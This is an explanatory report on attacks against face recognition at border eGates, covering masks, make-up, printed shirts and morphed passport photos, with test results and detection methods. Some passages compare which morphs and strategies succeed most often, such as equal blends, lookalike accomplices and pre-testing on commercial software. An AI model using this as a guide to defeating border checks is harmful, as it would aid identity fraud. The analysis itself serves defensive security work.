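A wanted person cannot get through an ordinary eGate just by hiding their face, because a traveller who doesn't match their own passport is sent to an officer. The database queries would also have found the wanted person's name. They therefore have to use somebody else's passport and impersonate its owner.

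Hiding one's own identity matters where an agency also searches for travellers' faces in a database. Cameras in the hall might compare travellers with a watchlist of photos, or a registration system might check whether a new visitor has enrolled before under another name. An impostor who looks enough like the passport's owner to pass the gate may also avoid being identified by these searches.

### Why a phone is easier to attack

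Someone attacking a face check on a phone can work in private and try again after a failure, but someone who fails at a supervised gate may have to explain to an officer why they have another person's passport. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, a 2021 overview, states that most modern systems without attack detection are vulnerable to simple attacks that an ordinary person would easily notice. A supervised gate has an officer nearby who could notice them. Busch argues that face recognition cannot be used reliably without supervision, because too few systems can detect an inanimate copy of a face.

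The agency also owns the camera, controls the lighting and can make sure only one traveller stands in front of it. It can add sensors that a phone may lack.

Supervision by an officer helps less against a realistic mask or skilled make-up, because the attacker doesn't have to hold anything up to the camera. It also works only if the officer is looking at the right moment.

### Photos, screens and printed shirts

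*Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) lists results from earlier tests with printed photos and screens. Neurotechnology's VeriLook matched 100% of the high-quality copies at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, ten times stricter than the Frontex limit. The list omits the software version and the number of attacks. A product from ROC matched 84.5% at an FMR of 0.1%.

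These rates are high because a good copy of a photo shows the right person's features. A matcher compares features and does not check whether a living person is in front of the camera. Raising the match threshold is therefore a poor defence against a good copy.

Ibsen and colleagues also tested T-shirts printed with faces, which border agencies had already identified as a possible attack. They used 1,608 pictures of eight people wearing 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. At an FMR of 0.1%, an unnamed commercial system matched these pictures to the image printed on the shirt in 99.6% of 1,605 comparisons, and to other versions of the same face in 96.7% of 14,445 comparisons.

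The team gave the matcher only the cropped face from the shirt. In the full pictures, face-detection software usually found the wearer's own face as well, unless the wearer had covered it. A gate could call an officer when it detects two faces, and a traveller who covers their face is likely to attract attention anyway.

### Silicone masks

The clearest test of named products is by Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Custom silicone Face Masks*. They used three phones to photograph eight masks of real people, each costing about $4,000. The table shows how often each product matched a mask to the person it portrayed, at the vendor's threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

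| Phone | Mask comparisons | Cognitec FaceVACS 9.1.4 | Neurotechnology VeriLook 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone X | 247 | 19.02% | 10.12% |
| Samsung S7 | 181 | 3.31% | 12.21% |
| Samsung S8 | 195 | 20.51% | 28.20% |

At the vendors' threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, neither product matched any of the masks. Neither rejected a genuine pair in this test, either at that threshold or at the looser one.

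Ramachandra and colleagues conclude that VeriLook was the more vulnerable product, but the difference is small. Based on the percentages, VeriLook accepted about 102 of 623 comparisons as matches and Cognitec about 93, and Cognitec did worse on the iPhone pictures. Changing the phone changed Cognitec's match rate sixfold, so the camera and shooting conditions seem to matter at least as much as the choice of product.

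The zeros at the stricter threshold are encouraging, but they come from only eight masks. If 30% of all such masks were good enough to pass, a random set of eight would include no passing masks about 6% of the time (0.7^8 ≈ 0.06). The masks were also on stands, with artificial eyes, and Ramachandra and colleagues call for further tests with people wearing the masks. They note that the two commercial products appeared less vulnerable than research systems in an earlier study.

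### Make-up

For *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021), Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues collected pictures of skilled make-up artists from the internet. They tested an unnamed commercial system on 54 attempts to look like somebody else, 88 attempts at concealment and 366 pictures of people wearing ordinary make-up.

| FMR | Impersonations that matched the target | Concealments that avoided a match | Ordinary make-up: genuine pairs rejected |
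|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 53.7% | 89.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.001% | 20.4% | 97.7% | 7.5% |

A stricter threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone else but easier to hide one's own identity. This suits a gate that compares one traveller with one passport, because anyone who fails to match goes to an officer. The same setting is a problem for a camera searching for wanted people, because a missed match raises no alarm.

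The 68.5% success rate is probably close to a best case for an attacker, because make-up artists tend to publish their successes and the team selected sharp, roughly front-facing pictures. Earlier collections gave success rates of about 8% and up to 20% at the same false match rate (FMR). With only 54 attempts, chance could shift the result by about 12 percentage points either way.

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested make-up as a disguise, using two cameras set up to imitate a surveillance system. The software recognised participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with randomly chosen make-up and 1.22% with make-up designed to mislead it. The result applies to watchlist cameras in a terminal, not to the face comparison at a gate.

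### How attack detection works

Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks for signs that the camera is capturing something other than a live, undisguised face. Donida Labati and colleagues listed improving PAD among the main challenges for gate designers. Different methods check for different signs, and each misses some attacks.

- **Depth:** A depth camera measures the distance to many points on the face, so a flat photo or screen stands out. A shirt is harder because the fabric follows the wearer's body. In the T-shirt test, a depth check had an equal error rate of 16.3%, meaning that at one setting it missed 16.3% of attacks and flagged 16.3% of genuine faces. A mask has the shape of a face, so depth alone is unlikely to reveal it.
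- **Infrared:** Skin can look different from paper or silicone under near-infrared light, and a thermal camera records heat. Ramachandra and colleagues cite a thermal test on silicone masks with an equal error rate of 7.5%, but caution that a mask warms up while someone wears it.
- **Texture:** Software looks for fine patterns left by printing, screens or artificial skin. The best texture method in the silicone mask study made no errors when the training and test pictures came from the same phone. When they came from different phones, its equal error rate was between 25% and 41%. An agency therefore needs to test a detector with the camera in its own gates.
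- **Movement:** Software can examine a series of frames, or the system can ask the traveller to blink or turn their head. Such requests take time at a busy gate, and a person wearing a mask can still turn their head.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard that covers testing, defines separate error rates for the detector and for the complete system:

- Miss rate (APCER) = attacks that the detector passes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that kind.
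- False detection rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations.
- Impostor match rate (IAPMR) = impostor attacks that match the target in the complete system ÷ all impostor attacks of that kind.

Testers calculate attack rates separately for each kind of attack, because a good average could hide a serious weakness against one kind. They also need a rate for the complete system, because an impostor has to get past both the detector and the matcher. If the detector missed 10% of masks and the matcher accepted 20%, about 2% would succeed if the two results were independent. The actual rate could be higher, because a very realistic mask may be more likely to get past both.

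### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms used only ordinary colour pictures or video, with no depth or infrared data. Neurotechnology submitted two algorithms, and Cognitec did not take part.

The table gives miss rates for impersonation attacks in still pictures, with the false detection rate held at 1%. Ngan and colleagues consider this kind of setting suitable for eGates, where attacks are rare and queues need to be short. It would still send about 1 in 100 honest travellers to an officer, in addition to those the matcher rejects. NIST did not disclose the nature of attacks that few developers could detect.

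| Kind of attack | Pictures | Best single algorithm | neurotechnology-000 | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| The same pictures, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 30% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 74% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 91% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 65% | 0.6% |

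Neurotechnology's other entry, neurotechnology-001, missed every attack at this setting. It did detect attacks at another setting, where it missed only 1% of printed photos and screens but wrongly flagged 22% of genuine pictures. It probably gave so many genuine pictures a high attack score that no useful threshold could keep false detections to 1%.

The best algorithm differs from row to row. For example, cyberlink-002 led on undisclosed types 4 and 7 but missed 60% of the zoomed-in photos and screens. Mei Ngan said in Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* that some developers' algorithms caught two or three types, "but none caught them all".

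The zoomed-in pictures left out the attacker's hands and the edges of the paper or tablet, which raised Neurotechnology's miss rate from 10% to 30%. Gate software normally crops the face before comparing it, so a detector that receives only the crop loses some of the most useful evidence.

Adding together the scores of four of the stronger algorithms matched or beat the best single algorithm in every row. This result may be somewhat optimistic, because NIST chose the four partly for their performance on the same pictures. The combination is also slow. By NIST's timings, running the four algorithms one after another would take about 11 seconds per picture. Even in parallel, the slowest would take 3.7 seconds, whereas Frontex wants a gate to complete each attempt within one second. Newer software or faster hardware could reduce these times.

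Algorithms were generally worse at detecting the same attacks when their task was to find concealment. Neurotechnology's better entry missed 21% of ordinary protective face masks, and the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks. Combining algorithms improved detection of most, but not all, kinds of concealment. Video improved some developers' results, but neurotechnology-000 missed more concealment attacks in video (44%) than in stills from the same sessions (37%).

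These results matter most for gates without special sensors. Ngan and colleagues note that border checks in some countries have no hardware to detect such attacks and rely on software on a remote server. The tests do not cover sensors like the one Cognitec says it builds into its camera unit.

### Results from 2026

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the position of the lowest face in the whole picture with the top of the person's body. A face at chest height indicates an attack. The method separated all the shirt attacks from 152 genuine presentations, whereas the best detector in the 2022 study had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. The new method assumes that only one person is in view, which is realistic in a gate enclosure. It would not catch a mask or a photo that covers the attacker's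 own face, so a gate would still need other detection methods.

Other recent work is less specific to gates. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses an optical illusion and describes indoor security systems and biometric kiosks as possible targets. The experiment used pictures re-photographed from a laptop screen instead of living people. It set the matchers' FMR at 1% or 5%, 10 or 50 times the Frontex limit, so its match rates cannot be applied to a gate. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) addresses face recognition in general and proposes a detector for disguise make-up that examines both the whole face and separate regions.

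### Injected video and adversarial changes

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital picture or video directly into the software. Ngan and colleagues explain that this is a particular concern on personal devices, where software may not be able to tell a virtual camera from a real one. Remote enrolment and pre-travel apps are exposed for this reason. At a gate, the attacker would need access to the agency's equipment or network, which is a problem of computer security and staff access.

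Adversarial changes are patterns designed to make recognition software give the wrong answer. An attacker can add them to a digital picture before uploading it or wear them in front of a camera. In a small test cited by the 2022 T-shirt study, printed glasses made software identify the wearer as the target in an average of 67.58% of video frames. Wearable patterns could in principle work at a gate, but some attacks require detailed knowledge of the recognition system, which outsiders usually lack.

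Remote attacks could still affect a physical gate if the gate took its reference image from an app. An attacker who injected a false picture during enrolment could later match it at the gate without a disguise, so the gate's presentation attack detection would have nothing to detect.

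## How well do laboratory results predict what happens at real borders?

Laboratory tests correctly predicted that people could travel on morphed passports, and police in Slovenia have since confirmed dozens of cases. The tests are less reliable for predicting how often an attempt succeeds. Most start with a finished morph and leave out the official who has to accept the photo, and many use worse morphs than a careful attacker would.

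### The Slovenian passports

Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police described the best-documented cases at two biometrics meetings. NIST organised the second meeting in 2022, but its programme has no links to slides or video of the talk. The public details therefore come from Torkar's written answers to the audience and other people's summaries.

Torkar reported in September 2021 that there had been more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months, according to *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023). The travellers were Albanian citizens, and the sellers offered them a professional service with a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. The travellers paid between €15,000 and €30,000 and wanted refugee status there, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022).

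The same Biometric Update article reports that the cases began in 2020, when officers caught several passengers on one flight who had already passed through eGates. An alert Polish border guard caught one of them. The article is the only public source for the eGate claim, which matters most here, and it does not name the airport or the supplier of the gates, or say how many of the 40 or more travellers used one. The route doesn't reveal these details either, because Slovenia, Austria and Poland all belong to the Schengen area, where flights between member countries normally involve no border check.

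The accounts also differ on who found the morphs. Busch credits the airport police in Ljubljana. Both could be true if the arrest in Poland led to an investigation in Slovenia, but that link appears in neither account.

In NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022), Torkar says that police confirmed a morph in every case and identified both the users and the owners of the passports. For each customer, the crime group looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled them. The owners were therefore Slovenians, although Busch's slides describe the Albanians as the applicants. Police obtained two of the passports during the investigation and found that the fingerprints on the chip matched the real owner, which helped them prosecute. A gate that read fingerprints would probably have stopped the traveller.

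The group searched for lookalikes, so tests on random pairs are a poor guide to this crime. The most similar laboratory test is the study of twins and lookalikes, in which Cognitec 9.4.2 accepted most blends of lookalikes' faces, even when one face contributed more than the other.

### Other cases

The earliest known case dates from 2013, a year before the first laboratory demonstration. The German Federal Police found a British passport with a morph laminated over the original photo, according to *Facial morphing* (2019), a white paper on identity documents. The chip presumably still held the owner's picture, so this forgery could fool an officer but would not have helped at an eGate. At least four European countries had reported genuine passports issued with morphs, according to the same paper.

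In September 2018, German activists obtained an authentic German passport with a photo that blended one activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief (Busch, 2022). This tested the passport office rather than a gate, but it is useful evidence because the official accepted a morph that included a well-known politician.

The Australian cases are less certain. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes pictures that the Department of Home Affairs received through a phone app for travel authorisations. Some came from software imitating an Android phone, and each of these showed the inner part of a traveller's face blended into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. If either original photo included glasses, the result always had the same thin metallic frames with the lower rims missing. Prince suspects that a generative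 AI tool made the pictures but says the department cannot be certain without the original photos. The purpose may also have been different. Prince suggests that the blending helped the pictures pass the app's quality check as well as its face comparison, and suspects that travel agents were responsible for most of the app's false live captures. These attempts took place before travel and did not involve a gate.

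Ngan and Grother cite three sources for detected cases: Torkar's talk, a news report on the German activists, and Prince's presentation. Only Torkar's talk covers confirmed morphs that travellers used at a border.

### Why nobody knows how common morphs are

Ngan and Grother say the prevalence of morphs is unknown because agencies can't readily count them without technical means of detection. People who use morphs successfully look like ordinary travellers in the records, so the known cases are the failed attempts. Forty detected cases would mean 80 attempts if police catch half of them, or 4,000 if they catch one in 100. The Slovenian accounts give no basis for choosing between those figures.

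Surveys give very different impressions of how common morphs are. The EU's iMARS research project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, and about half had never found one, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. The others had found between one and five each, mostly because a person noticed something. That is about 50 cases at most, barely more than Slovenia reported in one year.

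In a survey at a NIST conference, however, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports the answers but does not identify the respondents. If they all counted different incidents, the total would exceed 2,300. But colleagues from one agency could have counted the same incidents, and the counts may include attempts made through a phone app.

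A third figure, more than 1,000 reported cases, lies between the two. Busch mentions it without giving a source, and Science Norway says border inspectors around Europe have found that many. The Science Norway article features Busch, so both reports probably have the same origin. When asked at a later workshop how frequent the attacks are, Busch said the question was "impossible to answer", according to Biometric Update.

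### Three commercial products and pictures from a simulated gate

A success rate can't be calculated from real cases, so the best substitute is a test whose live pictures resemble those from a gate. Ferrara and Franco ran such a test on three commercial SDKs that had done very well in NIST's one-to-one comparisons. They did not name the products. Each SDK used the threshold its vendor specifies for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the Frontex limit. The table shows the MMPMR, the share of morphs that matched both people.

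| Collection of morphs | Morphs | Live pictures per person | Range across the three SDKs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOLAB-1.0, digital | 80 | 1 | 90.00–98.75% | 95.00% |
| AMSL, compressed to fit a passport chip | 2,175 | 1 | 84.78–99.08% | 92.70% |
| MorphDB, digital | 100 | Varies | 50.00–78.00% | 62.67% |
| MorphDB, printed and scanned | 100 | Varies | 50.00–74.00% | 61.00% |
| SOTAMD, digital | 2,045 | 10 | 46.41–69.10% | 55.44% |
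| SOTAMD, printed and scanned | 3,703 | 10 | 42.07–69.89% | 52.20% |

SOTAMD is the most realistic of the four collections, and Ferrara and colleagues also used it for their MAP test. Its creators used seven methods to blend the faces of people of various ages and ethnic groups, then removed visible flaws. Its live pictures simulate eGate photos, with uneven lighting and some images in greyscale.

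Most of the drop in success rate, from about 95% on BIOLAB-1.0 and AMSL to 55% on SOTAMD, comes from unequal blends rather than gate pictures. BIOLAB-1.0 and AMSL contain only equal blends, whereas in half of SOTAMD's morphs one person supplies just 30%. SOTAMD's equal blends averaged 79.54% in digital form, which leaves a gap of only 13 to 15 percentage points for everything else, including the live pictures, the people chosen and the morphing methods. The gate pictures may have made more difference than this gap suggests, because ten pictures per person give an attacker more chances than one.

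According to NIST's log, Ferrara said at the 2022 NIST conference that poor lighting and ageing affect comparisons of genuine photos as well as morphs, and that gate software has to cope with both. Ferrara and Franco tested the three SDKs only on morphs, so their figures don't show how many honest travellers the software would have rejected using the same pictures.

### What changes a morph's chances

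SOTAMD's labels make it possible to compare different kinds of morph. These are averages for the three SDKs:

| Kind of morph | Digital | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blend | 79.54% | 72.86% |
| One person's share 30% | 31.92% | 31.57% |
| High quality | 77.43% | 73.00% |
| Low quality | 31.81% | 29.80% |
| Retouched by hand | 59.01% | 53.63% |
| Finished automatically | 54.37% | 49.99% |
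| Most successful morphing method | 78.33% | 77.13% |
| Least successful morphing method | 47.42% | 41.27% |

The blending weight again made a large difference, though an uneven blend still succeeded nearly a third of the time. This is consistent with a remark by Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police, reported by Biometric Update, that blending in 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match.

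Quality appears to matter as much as how evenly the two faces are blended, but the two labels may partly measure the same thing. The high-quality and equal-blend groups are nearly equal in size and success rate, and so are the low-quality and uneven groups. If most of the high-quality morphs were also equal blends, the table would be showing one effect twice.

Retouching morphs by hand added only about four or five points, so it probably helps mainly with getting past a person. Ferrara and Franco think an official would probably notice flaws in most morphs that come straight from an automatic tool.

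Among the printed and scanned morphs, uncompressed files succeeded 67.19% of the time and compressed ones 50.49%. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of compression, because there were 380 uncompressed files and 3,323 compressed ones, so the two groups cannot contain all the same morphs. In the AMSL collection, the SDKs accepted more than nine in ten morphs that were small enough for a passport chip. Printing made little difference in MorphDB, where the same 100 morphs lost less than two points on average.

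An attacker can also give the two people different shares of the photo's shape and colour. Ferrara and Franco tested this on 560 morphs for each combination of weights, with these average success rates:

| Wanted person's share of the colour | No share of the shape | 20% of the shape | 30% of the shape | 50% of the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% | 16.4% | 19.1% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
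| 50% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.2% |

A photo with the accomplice's exact face shape and an equal mix of the two people's colouring matched both of them 78.5% of the time. A conventional blend with 30% of each reached 43.8%. Ferrara and Franco say the first kind is no more likely than the second to alert an official, and that the difference is imperceptible, especially with lookalikes. They base this on their own inspection of several morphs, and an experiment with passport officers could easily give a different result.

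When both shares are zero, the photo is the accomplice's own. It still matched the other person 1.1% of the time on average, 11 times the nominal FMR. The counts are small, between three and eight photos out of 560 for each SDK, but the rate depends on how testers choose the pairs.

### Can officials spot a morph?

An accomplice who submits a morph needs a person to accept it. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people at the University of York to act as passport inspectors, without mentioning morphing beforehand. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, with a traveller on the left and a photo in a British passport frame on the right. The passport photo showed the traveller, a different person or one of five blends of the two.

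The participants accepted equal blends 68% of the time. They wrongly accepted 8% of photos of a different person and wrongly rejected 9% of genuine ones. When the traveller supplied 70% of the blend, the acceptance rate did not differ significantly from that for genuine photos. This is a problem for passport offices, because an accomplice can submit such a blend.

In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues told 42 other participants about morphs, showed them examples and let them answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". Acceptance of equal blends fell to 21%. Participants received both the briefing and the extra answer option, so their separate effects are unknown. Individual participants spotted between 14% and 100% of the equal blends, and some who were excellent at ordinary face matching were very poor at finding morphs.

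A briefing may help less in other conditions. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Robertson, at a 2026 workshop, described a study in which a briefing improved on an acceptance rate of just over two-thirds by only 10%. That does not fit the fall from 68% to 21%, so Robertson may have meant another experiment. The workshop's advice was to choose staff who are naturally good at matching unfamiliar faces.

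Professional experience doesn't seem to substitute for that talent. *Humans Vs. Algorithms* (Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann, 2019) summarises an earlier Bologna experiment in which 44 border guards and 543 members of the public judged 80 morphs. The guards accepted 74.92% of the morphs and the public 57.55%. The guards also accepted genuine photos more often, but only by four percentage points, so general leniency does not fully explain the result.

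Makrushin and colleagues consider those acceptance rates too pessimistic, because the comparison pictures were very similar in pose and lighting to the ones used to make the morphs. NIST avoids this problem in its software tests by comparing each morph with a new picture, as Patrick Grother told the 2022 conference.

Makrushin and colleagues ran a simulated border check online. After a short tutorial, participants looked at 15 passport photos and decided which were morphs. They then compared 15 more photos with videos of travellers walking up to a desk. The analysis covered 282 participants who knew none of the faces, including 49 who were already familiar with morphing.

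Participants made significantly more mistakes when comparing a photo with a traveller than when looking for morphs in photos alone. With photos alone, about 97% spotted one easy morph and 67% spotted a hard one. When comparing a photo with a video of a traveller, 72% correctly rejected one morph and only 55% rejected another. Familiarity with morphing helped slightly. The videos were only 320 by 240 pixels, which probably made the comparison harder than a real check. But the morphs came from automatic tools and weren't retouched, so some were easier to spot than a criminal's would be.

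In both tasks in this experiment, the algorithms made fewer errors than the people. One of the two face matchers was a commercial product, Luxand FaceSDK 6.5.1, and the other was free software. This result is hard to apply to gates because the commercial SDKs that Ferrara and Franco tested accepted most equal blends.

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) later tested more than ten times as many professionals as the Bologna experiment did. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, they compared 469 border guards, passport and visa officers, forensic examiners and other specialists with 100 people who had no such experience. Løvåsdal, of Norway's police directorate, told the NIST conference that performance varied very widely and that people who took longer were hardly more accurate, according to Biometric Update. Participants seemed to improve with practice.

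In all these experiments, people saw far more morphs than they would at work. In the York study, 35 of the 49 passport photos were blends. Una Kelly suggested at the NIST conference that examiners would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of photos were morphs. A passport office that wrongly rejected 9% of genuine photos, as the York participants did, would turn down 90,000 in every million honest applications. Its staff would soon have to become more lenient, which would also let more morphs through.

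However, an officer at a desk can also ask questions, look at the onward ticket and notice that several passengers on a flight have similar stories. Biometric Update does not report what alerted the Polish guard. Picture tests leave out these other clues, so they may understate how well an experienced officer can do in person, although little of this helps a clerk who handles an application remotely.

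### Putting the two checks together

An MMPMR covers only what happens once a passport with a morph exists, so it overstates the chance that a whole attack will work. As a rough illustration, suppose an official accepts an equal blend 68% of the time, as in the first York experiment, and the gate then matches it 79.54% of the time, as in SOTAMD. If the two results are independent, about 54% of attempts would succeed. If a briefed official accepts 21% of these blends, about 17% would succeed.

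For an uneven blend, an unwarned official might accept the photo nine times in ten, but the gate would match the wanted person only about a third of the time, so the attack would pass both checks 29% of the time. An attacker facing an unwarned official would therefore do better with the equal blend. These numbers combine experiments with different morphs and different people, so only the broad comparison is useful.

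The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses whatever morphs the software produces. Ferrara and Franco point out that a real criminal would discard morphs that seemed likely to fail and retouch the rest. In their results, keeping only the high-quality digital morphs raises the average from 55% to 77%. An attacker could buy an SDK and test a morph against new pictures of both people before applying for the passport, although this works less well if the gate uses different software.

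An attacker can also improve the odds at both checks by choosing a lookalike as the accomplice, as the group in Slovenia did. Many pairs in a research collection are not lookalikes, because researchers can only pair people who agreed to be photographed.

The number of pictures a gate takes could shift the result in either direction. According to Biometric Update, Ferrara told the NIST conference that gates use several frames and that vendors choose among them by different rules. A borderline morph gets repeated chances at a gate that accepts the first match, but only one chance at a gate that selects a single good frame. Ten separate pictures from a simulated gate cannot reproduce both designs.

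## What can detect morphed photos or keep them out of passports?

A passport office can best keep morphs out by taking the photo itself. Where applicants still supply their own photos, software can detect many morphs, but it also flags so many honest applicants that an alert is weak evidence of a morph. One of the leading detectors caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of normal photos, according to Biometric Update's report on figures Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026.

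### How detectors work

Single-image morph detection (S-MAD) checks a photo for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd edges around the iris and nostrils. It uses only the suspect photo, so a passport office can run it on a first application. The software finds and crops the face, then measures its texture or fine patterns, or passes it to a neural network. A classifier trained on labelled morphs and normal photos turns the result into a score, and the system flags any photo above a threshold.

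Each morphing tool leaves its own traces. A classifier learns the ones in its training pictures, but an attacker is free to use a different tool. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), the S-MAD entries generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%. The University of Bologna's detector missed only 5% of one set, which was made with software using Bologna's own morphing techniques. The gap remained in August 2025, when NIST said that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from a familiar tool but well below 40% from an unfamiliar one.

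Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana has tried to reduce this dependence. Its SelfMAD method trains a detector on artificial traces like those that morphing leaves, without making morphs. Biometric Update reports that this improved detection of unfamiliar and high-quality morphs.

Differential morph detection (D-MAD) needs a second photo that is known to be genuine, such as the one a gate has just taken. Busch describes a common design:

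1. Software prepares the passport photo and the live photo in the same way.
2. A face recognition network such as ArcFace converts each photo into a list of 512 numbers.
3. The detector combines the two lists.
4. A trained classifier decides whether the combination looks like two ordinary photos of one person or like a person and a morph.

The gate's matcher has already found the two photos similar enough to pass. The detector looks at how they differ, because a second person's features should change the numbers differently than age or lighting does. Ngan and Grother report that D-MAD works more consistently across morphing tools because it relies more on identity than on the traces a tool leaves.

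That reliance is a weakness when the live photo is poor. Busch shows that overexposure affects the detector's decisions. One remedy is to adjust the threshold to the quality of each picture. Another is to use the short videos that some gates record and give less weight to the bad frames. A competition for video-based detectors drew 24 valid entries in 2026, and Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising, according to Biometric Update. Lookalikes are probably a harder problem, since a blend of two similar faces differs little from either of them. The group in Slovenia chose its passport owners for that kind of resemblance.

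*Face Re-morphing* (2026) proposes blending the passport photo with the live one and measuring how much the similarity scores change. The change should stay within a natural range if the passport photo shows only the traveller, but the blending should have a different effect if the photo already includes somebody else's face.

### NIST's results from 2019 to 2026

NIST has published results for morph detectors since 2019, but has added new morphs along the way, so figures from different years are often not comparable. One set, called Manual, does allow a comparison over three years. It contains 323 morphs that people made with commercial software, and NIST tested them alongside more than a million normal photos. These are the best results that Ngan and colleagues reported at a false detection rate of 1%:

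| Date | Best detector | Kind | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | None of the four entries | Both | 0% |
| September 2021 | ntnussl-002 | S-MAD | 1.5% |
| November 2022 | secunet-002 | D-MAD | 64.3% |

The runner-up in 2022, a single-image detector, caught 4.6%. Almost all the progress on this set therefore came from one entry, by a company that also builds border gates. On NIST's other sets, secunet-002 missed 9% to 36% of morphs at the same setting. When Ngan and colleagues tightened the false detection rate to 0.1%, it missed all of them.

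A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on how many false detections are allowed. In 2020, an entry from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, had very high miss rates at a false detection rate of 1%. At 10%, it missed no more than 16% of morphs on any of the six sets NIST tried, but few operators could use that setting. Biometric Update reported a poll the same year in which operators wanted fewer than 1% false detections, and quoted Ngan's worry that they would otherwise switch the detector off.

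secunet has since improved its detector. In an undated account of its NIST results, secunet says that its latest version caught 82% of manually made morphs at a false detection rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. If these are the same 323 morphs, the company has halved its miss rate since 2022. It does not give a version number, and it has submitted at least two versions since then, secunet-003 in February 2025 and secunet-004 in January 2026.

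In NIST's August 2025 summary, the best differential detectors scored 72% to 90%, depending on how the morphs were made. Ngan's May 2026 figure of 72% is at the bottom of that range, so it may describe one of the harder sets of morphs. It is not evidence that detectors have got worse since secunet's 82%.

The gate supplier Vision-Box joined the evaluation in July 2025 with visionbox-001, according to NIST's log. NIST's summary table now compares all the algorithms at a false detection rate of 0.3%, which is stricter than the 1% in most older results. A fair comparison of Vision-Box with secunet uses figures from the same column of that table, not from a setting chosen by a vendor.

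Neurotechnology has submitted a single-image detector. Neurotechnology published these results as of December 2023:

| Set of morphs | Number of morphs | Missed at 10% false detections | Missed at 1% false detections | Best entry's misses at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, face area only | 1,346 | 40.9% | 62.4% | 25.9% |
| Automatic, from visa-like photos | 25,727 | 19.0% | 35.3% | 2.9% |
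| Manual | 323 | 71.5% | 96.6% | 35.7% |
| Printed and scanned | 3,604 | 12.3% | 76.3% | 16.9% |

On the hardest set, the detector caught about one morph in 30 at the stricter setting. The comparison in the last column is not entirely fair, because it seems to mix detectors that use a live photo with those that don't. The best result on the Manual set, 35.7%, is exactly what secunet-002 scored with a live photo. Even so, a passport office that relied on this version to check first applications would have missed most carefully made morphs.

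Detectors have done better on other benchmarks. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that partners in the EU's iMARS project had met their targets on all of Bologna's benchmarks. Their single-image detectors missed at most 10% of morphs while flagging fewer than 8% of normal photos, and the target false detection rate for differential detectors was 6%. Those rates are six to eight times the most that operators said they could accept.

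### Why most alerts are false

If 100,000 travellers use a set of gates and ten of them carry a passport with a morphed photo, a detector that catches 72% of morphs will find about seven. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,990 travellers, or about 1,000 people, so only about 0.7% of its alerts will be correct.

In general, if p is the share of travellers with a morph, d the share of morphs the detector catches and f its false detection rate, then:

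share of alerts that are real = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

The true value of p is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Morphs per 100,000 travellers | Morphs caught | Honest travellers flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 72 | 999 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 990 | 42% |

When morphs are rare, lowering a detector's false detection rate helps much more than catching a larger share of them. With ten morphs, moving secunet's detector from a 1% to a 4% false detection rate would catch about one more morph and flag 3,000 more honest people. If a detector could catch 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 0.1%, about one alert in 15 would be real.

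An alert is still somewhat informative. In the first row, the chance that a traveller has a morphed photo rises from one in 10,000 before the check to about one in 140 after an alert. The extra work may also be tolerable at some airports. A gate at Frontex's 5% limit for false non-matches already sends about 5,000 of every 100,000 honest travellers to an officer, and the detector would increase that number by up to a fifth.

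### Where to set the threshold

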